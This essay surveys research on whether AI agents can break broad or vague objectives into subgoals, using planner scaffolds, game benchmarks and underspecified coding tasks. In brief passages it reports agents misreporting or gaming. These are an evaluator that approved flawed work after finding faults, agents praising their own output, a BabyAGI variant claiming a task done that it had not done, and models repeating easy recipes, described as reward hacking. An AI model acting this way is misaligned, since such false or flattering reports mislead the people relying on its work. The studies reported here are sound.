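# Can AI agents set their own subgoals when given a broad or vague objective?

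## What it means to work from a broad aim

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with some memory and tools such as a web browser or a command line, so it can act over many steps instead of answering once. Companies sell agents for programming, research and office work. Most tests of agents fix the goal, the materials and the pass mark in advance, but people at work often start with much less. For example, a manager may ask someone to find out why customers are leaving. That person has to work out what would count as an answer, which leads to follow first and when to drop a lead.

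An open-ended objective is an aim, like the manager's, with no fixed route and no agreed test for when it is met. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that serves a larger one, and decomposition is splitting a large aim into workable subgoals.

### The parts of the ability

Setting subgoals sounds like one skill. It is at least six, and an agent can be good at some of them and hopeless at others. Suppose a company that builds a language model asks an agent to find out whether cheaper training data harms the model. (Training data is the text a model learns from. Text by human experts costs a lot, and text from another model costs very little.)

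The agent first has to infer what the requester wants. Harm might mean lower test scores, more false statements or ruder answers, and the company may care about only one of these. The request is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out information the agent needs to do the job as the requester wants, so the agent must guess, look for clues or ask. The agent then decomposes the task into subgoals: get both kinds of data, train a copy of the model on each, and compare the copies. Next it has to rank these subgoals, because the budget won't cover every comparison and a small experiment might answer the question before a big one starts.

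The agent also has to notice when a subgoal has failed. A crashed training run is easy to notice, but a run can also finish normally and produce a meaningless result because the two data sets share half their text. The agent must then reprioritize, often by backtracking, which means giving up an approach and returning to an earlier choice. Backtracking can be local, where the agent redoes one step, or project-level, where it abandons the whole approach and the work already done on it. Last, the agent has to judge when to stop. Researchers often use "research judgment" or "research taste" to mean skill in choosing which questions, experiments and results deserve effort.

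A final pass or fail does not show which part of the process failed. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) gives the example of a web-crawling job that might have failed because of the plan or the code. The study ran three open-source agent frameworks, each with two different models, on 34 programming tasks. The frameworks completed about half of the tasks, and the researchers had to sort the failures by phase of the task to learn about their causes.

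Some designers build the parts of a planner separately. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner by Webb and colleagues with six modules: a decomposer, an actor that proposes moves, a monitor that looks for errors, a predictor, an evaluator and an orchestrator. It does well on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. It has no module for working out what the requester wants and doesn't need one, because these puzzles come with a defined goal.

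### Five levels of specification

How much an agent has to work out depends on how much the requester has already worked out. The training-data request can take at least five forms.

(a) The requester can give the agent a list of steps: "Train one copy of the model on data set A and one on the cheaper data set B, with these settings. Run this test on both and report the scores." The agent writes working code and makes local repairs when a step breaks, but the requester has done everything else.

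(b) The aim can be to raise an automatic score, a number that a program computes to measure how well the agent is doing. An agent might be told, "This program scores the model. Get the score as high as you can with $1,000 of data." Someone else has already decided that a higher score is the goal, but the agent must still come up with ideas, order them and abandon the bad ones, which it can identify from the score.

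(c) The aim may be a question, such as "Does cheaper training data harm this model?" The agent must also define harm, design a fair comparison and decide how much evidence is enough. It has no score to measure its progress, and it has to find out by itself if its comparison is unfair.

(d) The user gives only a general direction, such as "We spend too much on training data. See what you can find out." The agent must also choose which question to answer. Price may hardly matter, for example, and duplicated text may be causing the overspending. The agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it picked a question nobody needed answered.

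(e) The agent is given no aim at all, only a statement such as "Here is a computer with the model and the data on it." It has to supply the aim and a reason for preferring it to any other.

Levels (a) to (e) differ in who chooses what to do, not in how hard the work is. A list of steps may call for very difficult engineering, and an agent given no aim can satisfy the request by writing a simple calculator program.

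In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, write its own tasks and keep notes in files between runs. The model reliably followed explicit instructions, even long ones that involved several files. It failed on deliberately vague requests, sometimes because it gave up too early and sometimes because it explored too little. When given no task at all, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several perfect-square checkers, and did so very well. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to training data, where such exercises are common. The results show that an agent can be good at carrying out tasks but bad at choosing them. However, the evidence is qualitative and the model was tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what the best systems do now.

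### How an agent runs, and where its plan sits

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The scaffold, often called a harness, is the software that runs the loop and supplies the model with tools, memory and rules. On each turn, the scaffold sends the model text containing the instructions, the request and everything that has happened so far. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it, adds the output to the text and sends the updated text back to the model.

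The model keeps no memory between turns, so the agent's plan exists only as text. At first that text sits in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. It shares that space with every web page and error message the agent has encountered since. As the window fills, models recall its contents less accurately, which engineers call context rot. Over a long run, the agent may also follow its original instructions less and less closely, which is called instruction drift.

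When the context window is nearly full, many scaffolds use compaction, in which the model summarizes the history and continues from the summary. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. In the training-data example, the history might include the sentence "I dropped the second comparison because the data sets overlap". If the summary keeps only "second comparison dropped", the agent may well run it again the next day or reuse the same overlapping data for the third comparison.

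An agent can also keep its plan in notes, which it writes to a file outside the context window and reads back later. In Anthropic's example, Claude was playing a Pokémon game, and its notes recorded that it had trained one creature for 1,234 steps and had gained eight levels toward a target of ten. Notes like these preserve a subgoal and the progress toward it through a reset, but they can omit information the agent needs later. Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent sometimes wrote down a result without the task that had produced it, and so set itself the same task again in the next run. Having it record the task, the action and the outcome together worked best. The agent also followed users' advice about which tasks to choose, but it never saved that advice, so it was lost after one run.

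A third arrangement splits the plan among several agents, with an orchestrator assigning work to subagents that each start with a fresh context window. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return a summary of one or two thousand. This keeps the details of the subagent's work out of the orchestrator's window, but the summary may omit a dead end or a doubtful assumption.

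Scaffolds can also set some of the subgoals. An engineer at Anthropic described in 2026 how he got Claude to build whole applications without help. One agent, the planner, turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Given a single sentence asking for a retro game maker, it planned 16 features over ten rounds of work. A separate evaluator graded each round, because agents tend to praise their own output. The evaluator also needed improvement, since in early runs it found real faults but then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. When a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out, the engineer removed the division into rounds, and the builder agent still worked coherently for over two hours. He kept the planner because without it the builder started work without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features.

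This is one engineer's account of his own company's model on a few projects. The planner was also Claude, with a prompt telling it to be ambitious about scope, so the model could set a broad plan when told to but did not do so by default. The engineer's general rule was that each component of a scaffold encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Readers of test results therefore need to check whether the subgoals came from the model, the scaffold or the person who wrote the prompt.

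### Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Programs have been setting subgoals for more than sixty years. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon helped to create in the late 1950s, used means-ends analysis. It compared the present state with the goal, picked out a difference between them and looked up an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not run yet, the program made enabling it a subgoal and applied the same procedure to that. But someone first had to give the program a test for the goal, a vocabulary for describing states, the operations with their conditions, a list of possible differences and a table linking each difference to the operations that reduce it.

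*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) examines problems that nobody has fully set up for the solver. It contrasts them with well-structured problems, which have six characteristics. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The others require, roughly, that someone can lay out the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge in advance, that this description matches the real world wherever the solver acts on it, and that the computation needed is practicable.

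An architect designing an original house starts with no test for a good house and no list of every material and shape to consider. Simon thought the architect copes by drawing structure from memory along the way. "House" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind roofing and utilities, and the heating system has its own requirements, such as holding the rooms at 70 degrees. At any given moment the architect is working on a fairly clear piece, so the problem is "well structured in the small" but ill structured in the large. The risk is that the architect forgets the reasons for an early choice and undoes it in a later step, so the finished house breaks a requirement that an earlier draft had met. An agent faces the same risk when its context is compacted.

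Simon concluded that solving ill-structured problems requires no fundamentally new mechanisms. The programs of his day mostly lacked a very large memory of knowledge that might become relevant, and language models now have something like one. If he was right, a system that performs well on well-specified pieces of work should be able to do much of what a broad aim requires, and its main remaining difficulty should be coordinating those pieces.

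Simon also took up the objection that the real thinking happens when someone structures a problem, before a program starts work on it. He and Newell had replied that, if so, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, since the solver could reuse its structure for the rest. That is a fair answer to the claim that solving is trivial, but it does not establish that a system good at solving will also be good at structuring. Simon granted that structuring takes up much of the effort, and most of the disagreement about agents today is about whether systems that solve problems well can also structure them.

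### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, two people built hobby-scale programs meant to turn a broad aim into steps using a loop and a prompt. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, posted Auto-GPT on March 30. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI at around the same time. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Nakajima had first hoped to automate an entire start-up.

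After the user typed in an objective, BabyAGI cycled through creating, executing and prioritizing tasks, using a database to store past results and retrieve the relevant ones (Belcic and Stryker, *What is BabyAGI?*). This design covered decomposition, ranking and reprioritizing, but the results disappointed nearly everyone. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware tried both programs and could not find one practical use that they handled well. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), GPT-4 could usually write a reasonable task list but then went off track. One early user complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting task one and never got to task two.

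*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) reports tests of four agents, built on GPT-4 and Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents often proposed plausible plans and carried out many individual steps, but they finished only the easiest tasks. One agent got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it failed to finish. Another, asked to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model and made up a data set to train it on.

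One cause of the loops was that small mistakes compounded. Understanding AI explains this with an experiment by Stephane Ross, who trained a network to copy his driving in a racing game. Ross rarely left the middle of the track, so the network had no examples of recovering from the edge, and it drove off the track after one small mistake. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating text, and it too had few examples of how to recover from its own errors.

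Nakajima's original BabyAGI also only wrote about its tasks and did not carry them out. In a forum thread, *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a user gave a modified BabyAGI the objective "Become a machine learning expert" and the first task of learning about tensors, a basic mathematical object. The program answered that it had already learned about them. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a task could count as done once the model had written a paragraph. An objective like that also has no end point, so a program that keeps creating tasks can always create another. Kahn warned that programs running in continuous loops could quickly run up substantial bills, since OpenAI charged for each call to its model.

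Agents got much better starting in the second half of 2024. Understanding AI credits this largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The heaviest training has therefore been on tasks close to levels (a) and (b), and it is unclear how far the gains extend to (c) and (d).

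Agents still get stuck in endless loops, though some of the causes now have little to do with the model's judgment. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports a scan of 6,549 agent projects that confirmed 68 endless-loop faults in 47 of them. In every case, the scaffold let a step repeat without a firm limit. One planner, for instance, kept asking the model for a plan until the reply came back in a readable format. A counter that limited the number of attempts would fix that.

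### Why tests favour the well-specified end

Simon's first mark of a well-structured problem also describes a good benchmark task fairly well. If a laboratory compares ten models on 100 tasks with five tries each, it has 5,000 results to grade. A program can grade them overnight at almost no cost and with consistent results, and nobody can accuse it of favoring one company's model. Experts would need months, and they would disagree with one another. Test builders therefore write tasks that a program can grade. To do that, they must first decide what the requester wants, what counts as success and when the work is finished, so much of the choosing is done before the agent starts.

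An automatic score can also mislead. Simon's example was a chess program, which cannot calculate the best move and maximizes an approximate measure instead. The move with the highest value may be far from the one that wins. With a fixed pass mark, an agent also usually gets no credit for noticing that the question is a bad one.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). This measure has the same limit to the extent that it relies on tasks a program can mark. Evidence about broader aims has to come from several less tidy study designs. Games and simulated worlds let an agent pick its own subgoals over thousands of steps, but the designer has fixed what the world contains and often built in a score. Software and office tasks with loose instructions look more like real work, but researchers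 usually make them by deleting details from a complete task, so a hidden right answer remains. In research tasks with an automatic score, the agent can use the score to see which ideas failed, so it skips one of the hard parts of research.

Shadow evaluations give an agent the research question of an unpublished paper and have the paper's authors grade its answer. They reach level (c), but authors' time is scarce, the cases are few, and the graders have already chosen their own approach to the question. Follow-up studies and papers written by agents come closest to level (d), but readers need to know how many attempts people discarded before presenting the good one. The AI Village, a long field experiment with groups of agents, is longer and messier than any benchmark, but nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. Usage records cover far more work than any experiment, but users choose what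 to hand over and step in when things go wrong, and many of the figures come from companies measuring their own products.

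## Tests in games and simulated worlds

Researchers can use games to watch an agent choose subgoals without risking real damage. They can also change one object in the game world and run the whole game again. In some games, researchers tell the agent what counts as winning and let it choose the steps. In others, the agent has to find out what counts as winning, or the game has no way to win.

### Games with a stated goal

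*SELFGOAL* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scaffold for agents that have a clear aim but almost no guidance on their next step, such as an agent that has to make the most money in an auction. The scaffold stores written subgoals in a tree, with the broad aim at the root and more specific advice on the branches, and extends the tree while the agent plays.

Each turn starts with a search, in which the scaffold describes the game state to the model, lists the subgoals at the tips of the tree and prompts the model to pick the few that would help most now. The act module adds the chosen subgoals to the prompt, and the model makes its move. The decomposition module then prompts the model for more specific subgoals that follow from each one it just used, given the move and its result. Many of these repeat advice already in the tree, so the scaffold discards any new subgoal whose similarity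 to the existing tips is above a threshold. The tree stops growing once several rounds in a row add nothing new.

In one game, for example, the tree began with the advice to contribute strategically, depending on what the other players did. Later it included a rule specific enough for an agent to use, which was to put in fewer tokens that round if the group's average contribution had been rising.

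That game was a public goods game, in which five players each decide in private how many tokens to put into a pot, and the game doubles the pot and splits it equally. A player gets back only two fifths of each token they put in, so they always lose tokens by contributing. The other three games were an auction of 15 items, a negotiation in which two agents try to end up with equal profits, and a contest to guess two thirds of the average of everyone's guesses.

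Yang and colleagues tested seven models in each game and compared SelfGoal with four other scaffolds. SelfGoal did best in 26 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though its margins varied widely. In the auction, GPT-3.5 reached a skill rating of 27.40 with SelfGoal and 22.85 with the next-best scaffold, while GPT-4 reached 39.02 and 38.98. In ScienceWorld, a simulated world with longer tasks for a single agent, SelfGoal raised GPT-4o mini's average score from 20.68 to 24.34.

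SelfGoal used about five times as much computation as the baseline, so part of the gain might come just from asking the model more questions. But a smaller version that added only two subgoals at a time still beat the baseline, and it used less computation than a rival scaffold that also splits up goals. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 played the auction and the negotiation in every run, but GPT-4 wrote the tree of subgoals in some of them. GPT-3.5's rating was about three points higher in both games when it used GPT-4's tree. It did better because it had better subgoals, which is good evidence that setting subgoals is a separate skill from acting on them.

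The number of subgoals also mattered. A strict filter kept the tree shallow and its advice vague, while a loose one let in many near-duplicates. The search step then picked several subgoals that meant the same thing.

These games are still less open-ended than they seem, because the researchers had already decided what a good result was. In the public goods game, all five players would double their tokens if everyone contributed everything they had. But the researchers scored lower contributions as better play, so an agent that took its broad aim as a reason to cooperate would do badly. The scaffold also prompts the model to decompose its subgoals as the game goes on, so the results don't show that the model would do so unprompted.

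*SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) tested how much subgoals matter by deliberately damaging them. The test used TextCraft, a simplified text version of Minecraft in which the player must gather raw materials and craft a series of intermediate items in the right order. A language model used 50 example games to write a short program that splits any example into subgoals, such as owning six birch planks, and was not used after that. The researchers then used these subgoals to train a tiny network with 11 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). One part of the network, the manager, proposes the next subgoal, and another, the employee, tries to reach it.

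This system made the target item in 56% of games, compared with 58% when the researchers wrote the subgoals by hand and 28% when it had no subgoals. Success also fell when Lu and colleagues removed the quantities from the subgoals, leaving "birch planks" without a number. Wrong subgoals lowered success far more than vague ones. When the researchers replaced a quarter of the item names with other names, success dropped to 9%, well below the result with no subgoals, and when they replaced all of them, it dropped to 2%.

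The size of that drop probably doesn't carry over to today's agents. The tiny network has no knowledge beyond its training, so it can't detect an absurd subgoal, whereas a large language model told to collect sand for a wooden door might well reject that subgoal. Still, confidently following a wrong subgoal can plausibly hurt an agent's performance more than having no plan, and an agent that sets its own subgoals needs some way to catch the wrong ones.

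In a further test, Lu and colleagues removed the manager and gave the employee a fixed list of sound, achievable subgoals. The system succeeded only 24% of the time, slightly less often than with no plan, because it couldn't recover when the employee missed a subgoal.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent takes up a subgoal only when it is useful. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It was given a complete text map of a small grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square.

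On one set of maps, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent needed a key to open it. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, but the agent had to work out that it should get the key first. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key in place. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. On a third set of maps, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected that key in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half expected for an agent with no preference.

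Each of these two-route maps was paired with a copy that had no key. The agent reached the goal on 71.4% of the maps with a key and 75.5% of those without. With only about 100 pairs, a gap of four points could easily be chance, and the share of optimal moves was slightly higher on the maps with a key. So there is fairly good evidence that the agent is drawn towards the key, but not that this lowers its success rate.

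Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, because keys usually lead to progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't always override this association. Similarly, when Nachkov and colleagues let their agent choose its own tasks, it kept writing calculators and prime-number checkers. In both cases, the agent seems to have pursued something because it resembled what is usually done in such situations.

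Some wrong moves had a different cause. Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct the map the model seemed to be working from. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases the agent apparently had the correct goal but was mistaken about its own location or the goal's. The figure is rough because the reconstruction gets only about 70% of the squares right, but it shows that an observer could easily mistake an error about the map for a wrong goal.

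In all of these tests, the agent could see the whole map. When the researchers hid distant squares behind fog, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls, retraced its steps for no reason and walked towards dead ends it had already found. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned past moves. The researchers thought these failures would interfere with their measurements, so they dropped the fog from the study. That was sensible for their purpose, but deciding what to explore and remembering what has already failed are a large part of working from a broad aim.

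### Games that hide the goal

The ARC Prize Foundation built a set of games around those abilities. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how each game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and doesn't explain how to win.

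The agent has to press keys to see what moves, work out which colored shapes are objects and which are walls, and guess what ends the level. Then it has to plan a route to that goal and drop the guess if it is wrong. Random play sometimes gets through the first level. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, and the designers ran up to a million random moves on a game to check that random play couldn't beat them.

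The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, capped slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. The agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

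As a result, an agent that finished every level of every game, but took five times as many actions as the person, would score 4%, so a score of 5% doesn't mean that an agent solved one game in 20. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The foundation's statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some ordinary people can solve each game at first sight, though a typical person wouldn't solve them all.

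When the foundation released the set in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among language models, at 0.50%, ahead of the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by late July, about four times the previous record. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That figure comes from the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep.

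Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the history when it gets long. Many people compared this 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes a better model with a better memory. (TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage.)

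OpenAI had already found in July that memory made a large difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder reports that Sol scored 38.3% overall with these settings. That is almost five times 7.8%, so OpenAI's tripling must start from a different figure, and the two scores can't be treated as results from one controlled test.

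### Who does the planning

Some scaffolds do part of the planning for the model, which may help explain how a scaffold can add 37 points to a model's score. Before the release, the foundation paid researchers to build harnesses while they could see a few of the public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that people had built their own ideas about the games into such harnesses, and that those ideas worked only in games they fit. It keeps these results off its official leaderboard.

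As ARC Prize describes it, the Provider Adapter supplies memory but no advice about games, so the model still has to guess the rules and goals itself. ARC Prize reports that Astra described unfamiliar games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. The adapter keeps these conclusions from one move to the next, whereas with the Standard harness the model loses anything it doesn't write down.

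Some of the cost figures support this reading. The adapter run scored much higher but cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run. TNW reports that on tasks both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, as one would expect if the model kept having to work things out again in the Standard harness. Keeping the history apparently helped more than thinking harder about each move, since Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its result at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

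François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts settings like these as fair if a company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers, though he grants that they make results from different companies harder to compare. That seems about right. The 99.9% score is the better estimate of what Astra can do as a working system. The 62.7% score also depends on how well Astra decides what to write down, a skill that an agent working for weeks will need however good its memory settings are.

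Either score is far higher than those from March. An agent can now enter a small, unfamiliar world and work out what it is supposed to achieve there. ARC Prize says Astra took fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The best models probably no longer have the trouble with fog and dead ends that GPT-5.1 had.

One reason for some caution is that companies might have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, because a Gemini model correctly used their color code in its reasoning without having been told it. The ARC-AGI-3 games that produce the official scores are private, and the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones, which makes such training harder but not impossible.

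The other reason is that the test measures goal inference rather than goal-setting. *ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it covers and describes an agent that decides what to aim for. But each game has one win condition, which its designer chose and the agent has to find. This resembles working out what a requester wants, with the large advantage that the win condition never changes and the level always ends when the agent meets it.

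### Choosing when no goal is correct

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) studied which goals models choose in a game with no win condition. They used a potion-making game that 175 people had played in an earlier study. On each turn, the player picks one of six potions to attempt, chooses ingredients in order, and learns whether the recipe was right. Some potions need two ingredients and some need four, and a few recipes build on others.

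After some practice, players had 144 turns in which they could attempt whatever they liked. They then took an unannounced test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could infer from the others. Human players received no extra pay for learning any recipe, so they chose for themselves what to learn. A player who repeated one easy recipe for the whole session would succeed on nearly every turn but fail most of the test.

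The researchers ran a text version 50 times on each of five models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro are general-purpose models, while Centaur was trained on psychology experiments to imitate people. GPT-5 and Qwen3 behaved roughly like that imaginary player. They succeeded more often than people during the free turns, but their results fell sharply in the test. Claude did poorly throughout. Gemini learned nearly all the recipes and came closest to the human pattern, but its runs varied much less than people do.

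People got 40% of their recipes right during the free turns and 64% in the test. They spread their attempts widely across the six potions, and many worked through the possible ingredient orders systematically, which no model did to the same degree. Most models repeated the previous potion more often than people did, and several had a tendency, unrelated to learning, to pick whichever potion was listed first.

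Asking three of the models to reason step by step raised their success during the free turns above the human level. It also somewhat reduced the later drop for GPT-5 and Qwen3, but it barely changed which potions GPT-5 chose. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini to act like the university students in the original study had little effect. The main differences remained when the researchers replaced every name with a nonsense word, so the results did not depend much on the potions.

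Molinaro and colleagues describe repeating a known recipe as "reward hacking", meaning that the model exploits an easy source of positive feedback. That term is a bit harsh, because nobody had asked the models to learn all the recipes, and making the same potion 144 times is a legitimate response to being invited to make potions. The researchers also say that matching human choices isn't always desirable. The study does show that, when left to choose, most of these models defaulted to quick success over learning something they might need later, and did so in nearly the same way every time. The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, so newer systems may well behave differently.

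Nachkov and colleagues also found that their small agent, which wrote its own tasks, didn't look at the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged exploration. When the prompt did, the agent often got stuck rereading the same files. They point out that developers have probably never trained such a model to generate tasks, and they expect that training could fix this. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores makes that more plausible, but a game with a win condition gives training something to reward, and it is much less obvious what to reward when the agent must choose a worthwhile task.

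### How far the results carry over to work

Factorio, a game about building automated factories, comes closer to a business aim than a puzzle does. In *Factorio Learning Environment*, Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025) gave language models an "open-play" mode in which the task was to build the largest factory they could on a freshly generated map. This mode has no last level, so an agent has to keep deciding whether to expand what it has or invest in something better. The models of early 2025 discovered some useful investments, such as electric drills, but they never automated the production of electronic circuits, which takes a longer chain of steps. This result is weak evidence about models several generations newer. The agent can still judge which of two factories is better by their size, whereas a manager who wants to know why customers are leaving has no such measure for comparing two half-finished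 explanations.

Games also lack some of the worst difficulties of vague work. The ARC Prize Foundation checked that people could finish each game, and most attempts took only a few minutes, so an agent that is stuck has good reason to keep trying. An office agent may be looking for an answer that the available data can't give, in which case it may be right to stop and say so. In a game the agent can also press keys to see what happens. Experimenting on a company's customer database is riskier, and the agent would often do better to ask someone, which it can't do in any of these games.

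Failure to find the goal of a ten-minute puzzle may be no better a guide than success to whether an agent can find the goal of a vague project. Sol's low scores on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because, by its own account, the same model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. A good part of the failure came from a test set-up that discarded the model's reasoning after each move.

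## Software and office work under loose instructions

At work, unlike in these games, an agent can usually ask someone what they want. Programming is convenient for studying whether it does, because many tasks come with automated tests. Researchers can remove details from the instructions, keep the tests, and see how the agent handles the missing details.

### The same task with fewer details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from real Python projects. The agent changes the project's code to resolve an issue, and automated tests then check the result.

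The researchers tested agents on three versions of each issue. In the full version, the agent got the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden version, it got only a short summary by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was told to leave out enough detail that an agent couldn't solve the issue from the summary alone. In the interactive version, the agent got the same summary but could ask questions of a second copy of GPT-4o, which played the user. This simulated user had the full report and knew which files needed changing.

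All six models resolved the most issues with the full version and the fewest with the hidden one. Asking questions raised performance by up to 74% over the hidden version. With the user's answers, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 89% as many issues as with the full version. The figure was up to 80% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures measure how much the answers helped, but the agents had been told that the user was holding back details and that they had to ask. In a second experiment, each agent randomly got either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask. A neutral prompt included an instruction to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one contained a warning that the agent's success depended on having all the details. A perfect agent would ask about every summary and never about a full report, so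 it would score zero in every column below.

| Model | Neutral prompt: didn't ask about a summary | Neutral prompt: asked about a full report | Strong prompt: didn't ask about a summary | Strong prompt: asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
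| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 came close, and only with the strong prompt. Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when pushed, so its questions don't show that it had noticed a gap. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even though it does about as well as Sonnet 4 on the ordinary version of the test. Noticing missing information therefore seems to be a separate skill from programming. The researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, which may be unfair to agents that explore longer before asking.

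When the prompt didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any and investigated or guessed instead. Sonnet 4 searched the code at length and tried several fixes, which made its runs so expensive that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the hidden issues. Qwen 3 Coder relied more on what it remembered. Given a vague issue about how a program should read two-digit years, it recalled the relevant standards, assumed the program's cutoff was wrong, and fixed it correctly. Some models may also have seen the real fixes in training, since these projects are public.

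The Sonnet models also asked better questions. They explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program was failing. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know. When the researchers forced Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions, it sometimes learned which file to change but still searched for it.

The experiment tests whether an agent can work out what the requester wants, but it hardly tests whether the agent can set subgoals. Every prompt listed the steps: exploring the code, writing a script that reproduces the error, editing the code, rerunning the script and considering unusual cases. Each missing detail also had a definite answer, which the simulated user would give on request. The summaries were usually vaguer than real issues, since even poor reports tend to include more code and error messages. All six models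 date from 2024 or 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each kind of missing information affects an agent's success at programming, and uses the results to train models to ask the most useful questions. This is a sensible aim, because each question takes the user's time and an agent that asks about everything isn't much help.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), contains 1,320 office tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert seven hours on average, and other experts compare the model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. The prompt normally supplies everything the model needs. The paper acknowledges that in real life it often takes effort to find out what to work on, and it reports that models performed worse when given less context. Models can't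 ask questions during the tasks, so a model that lacks a fact has to find it in the files or guess.

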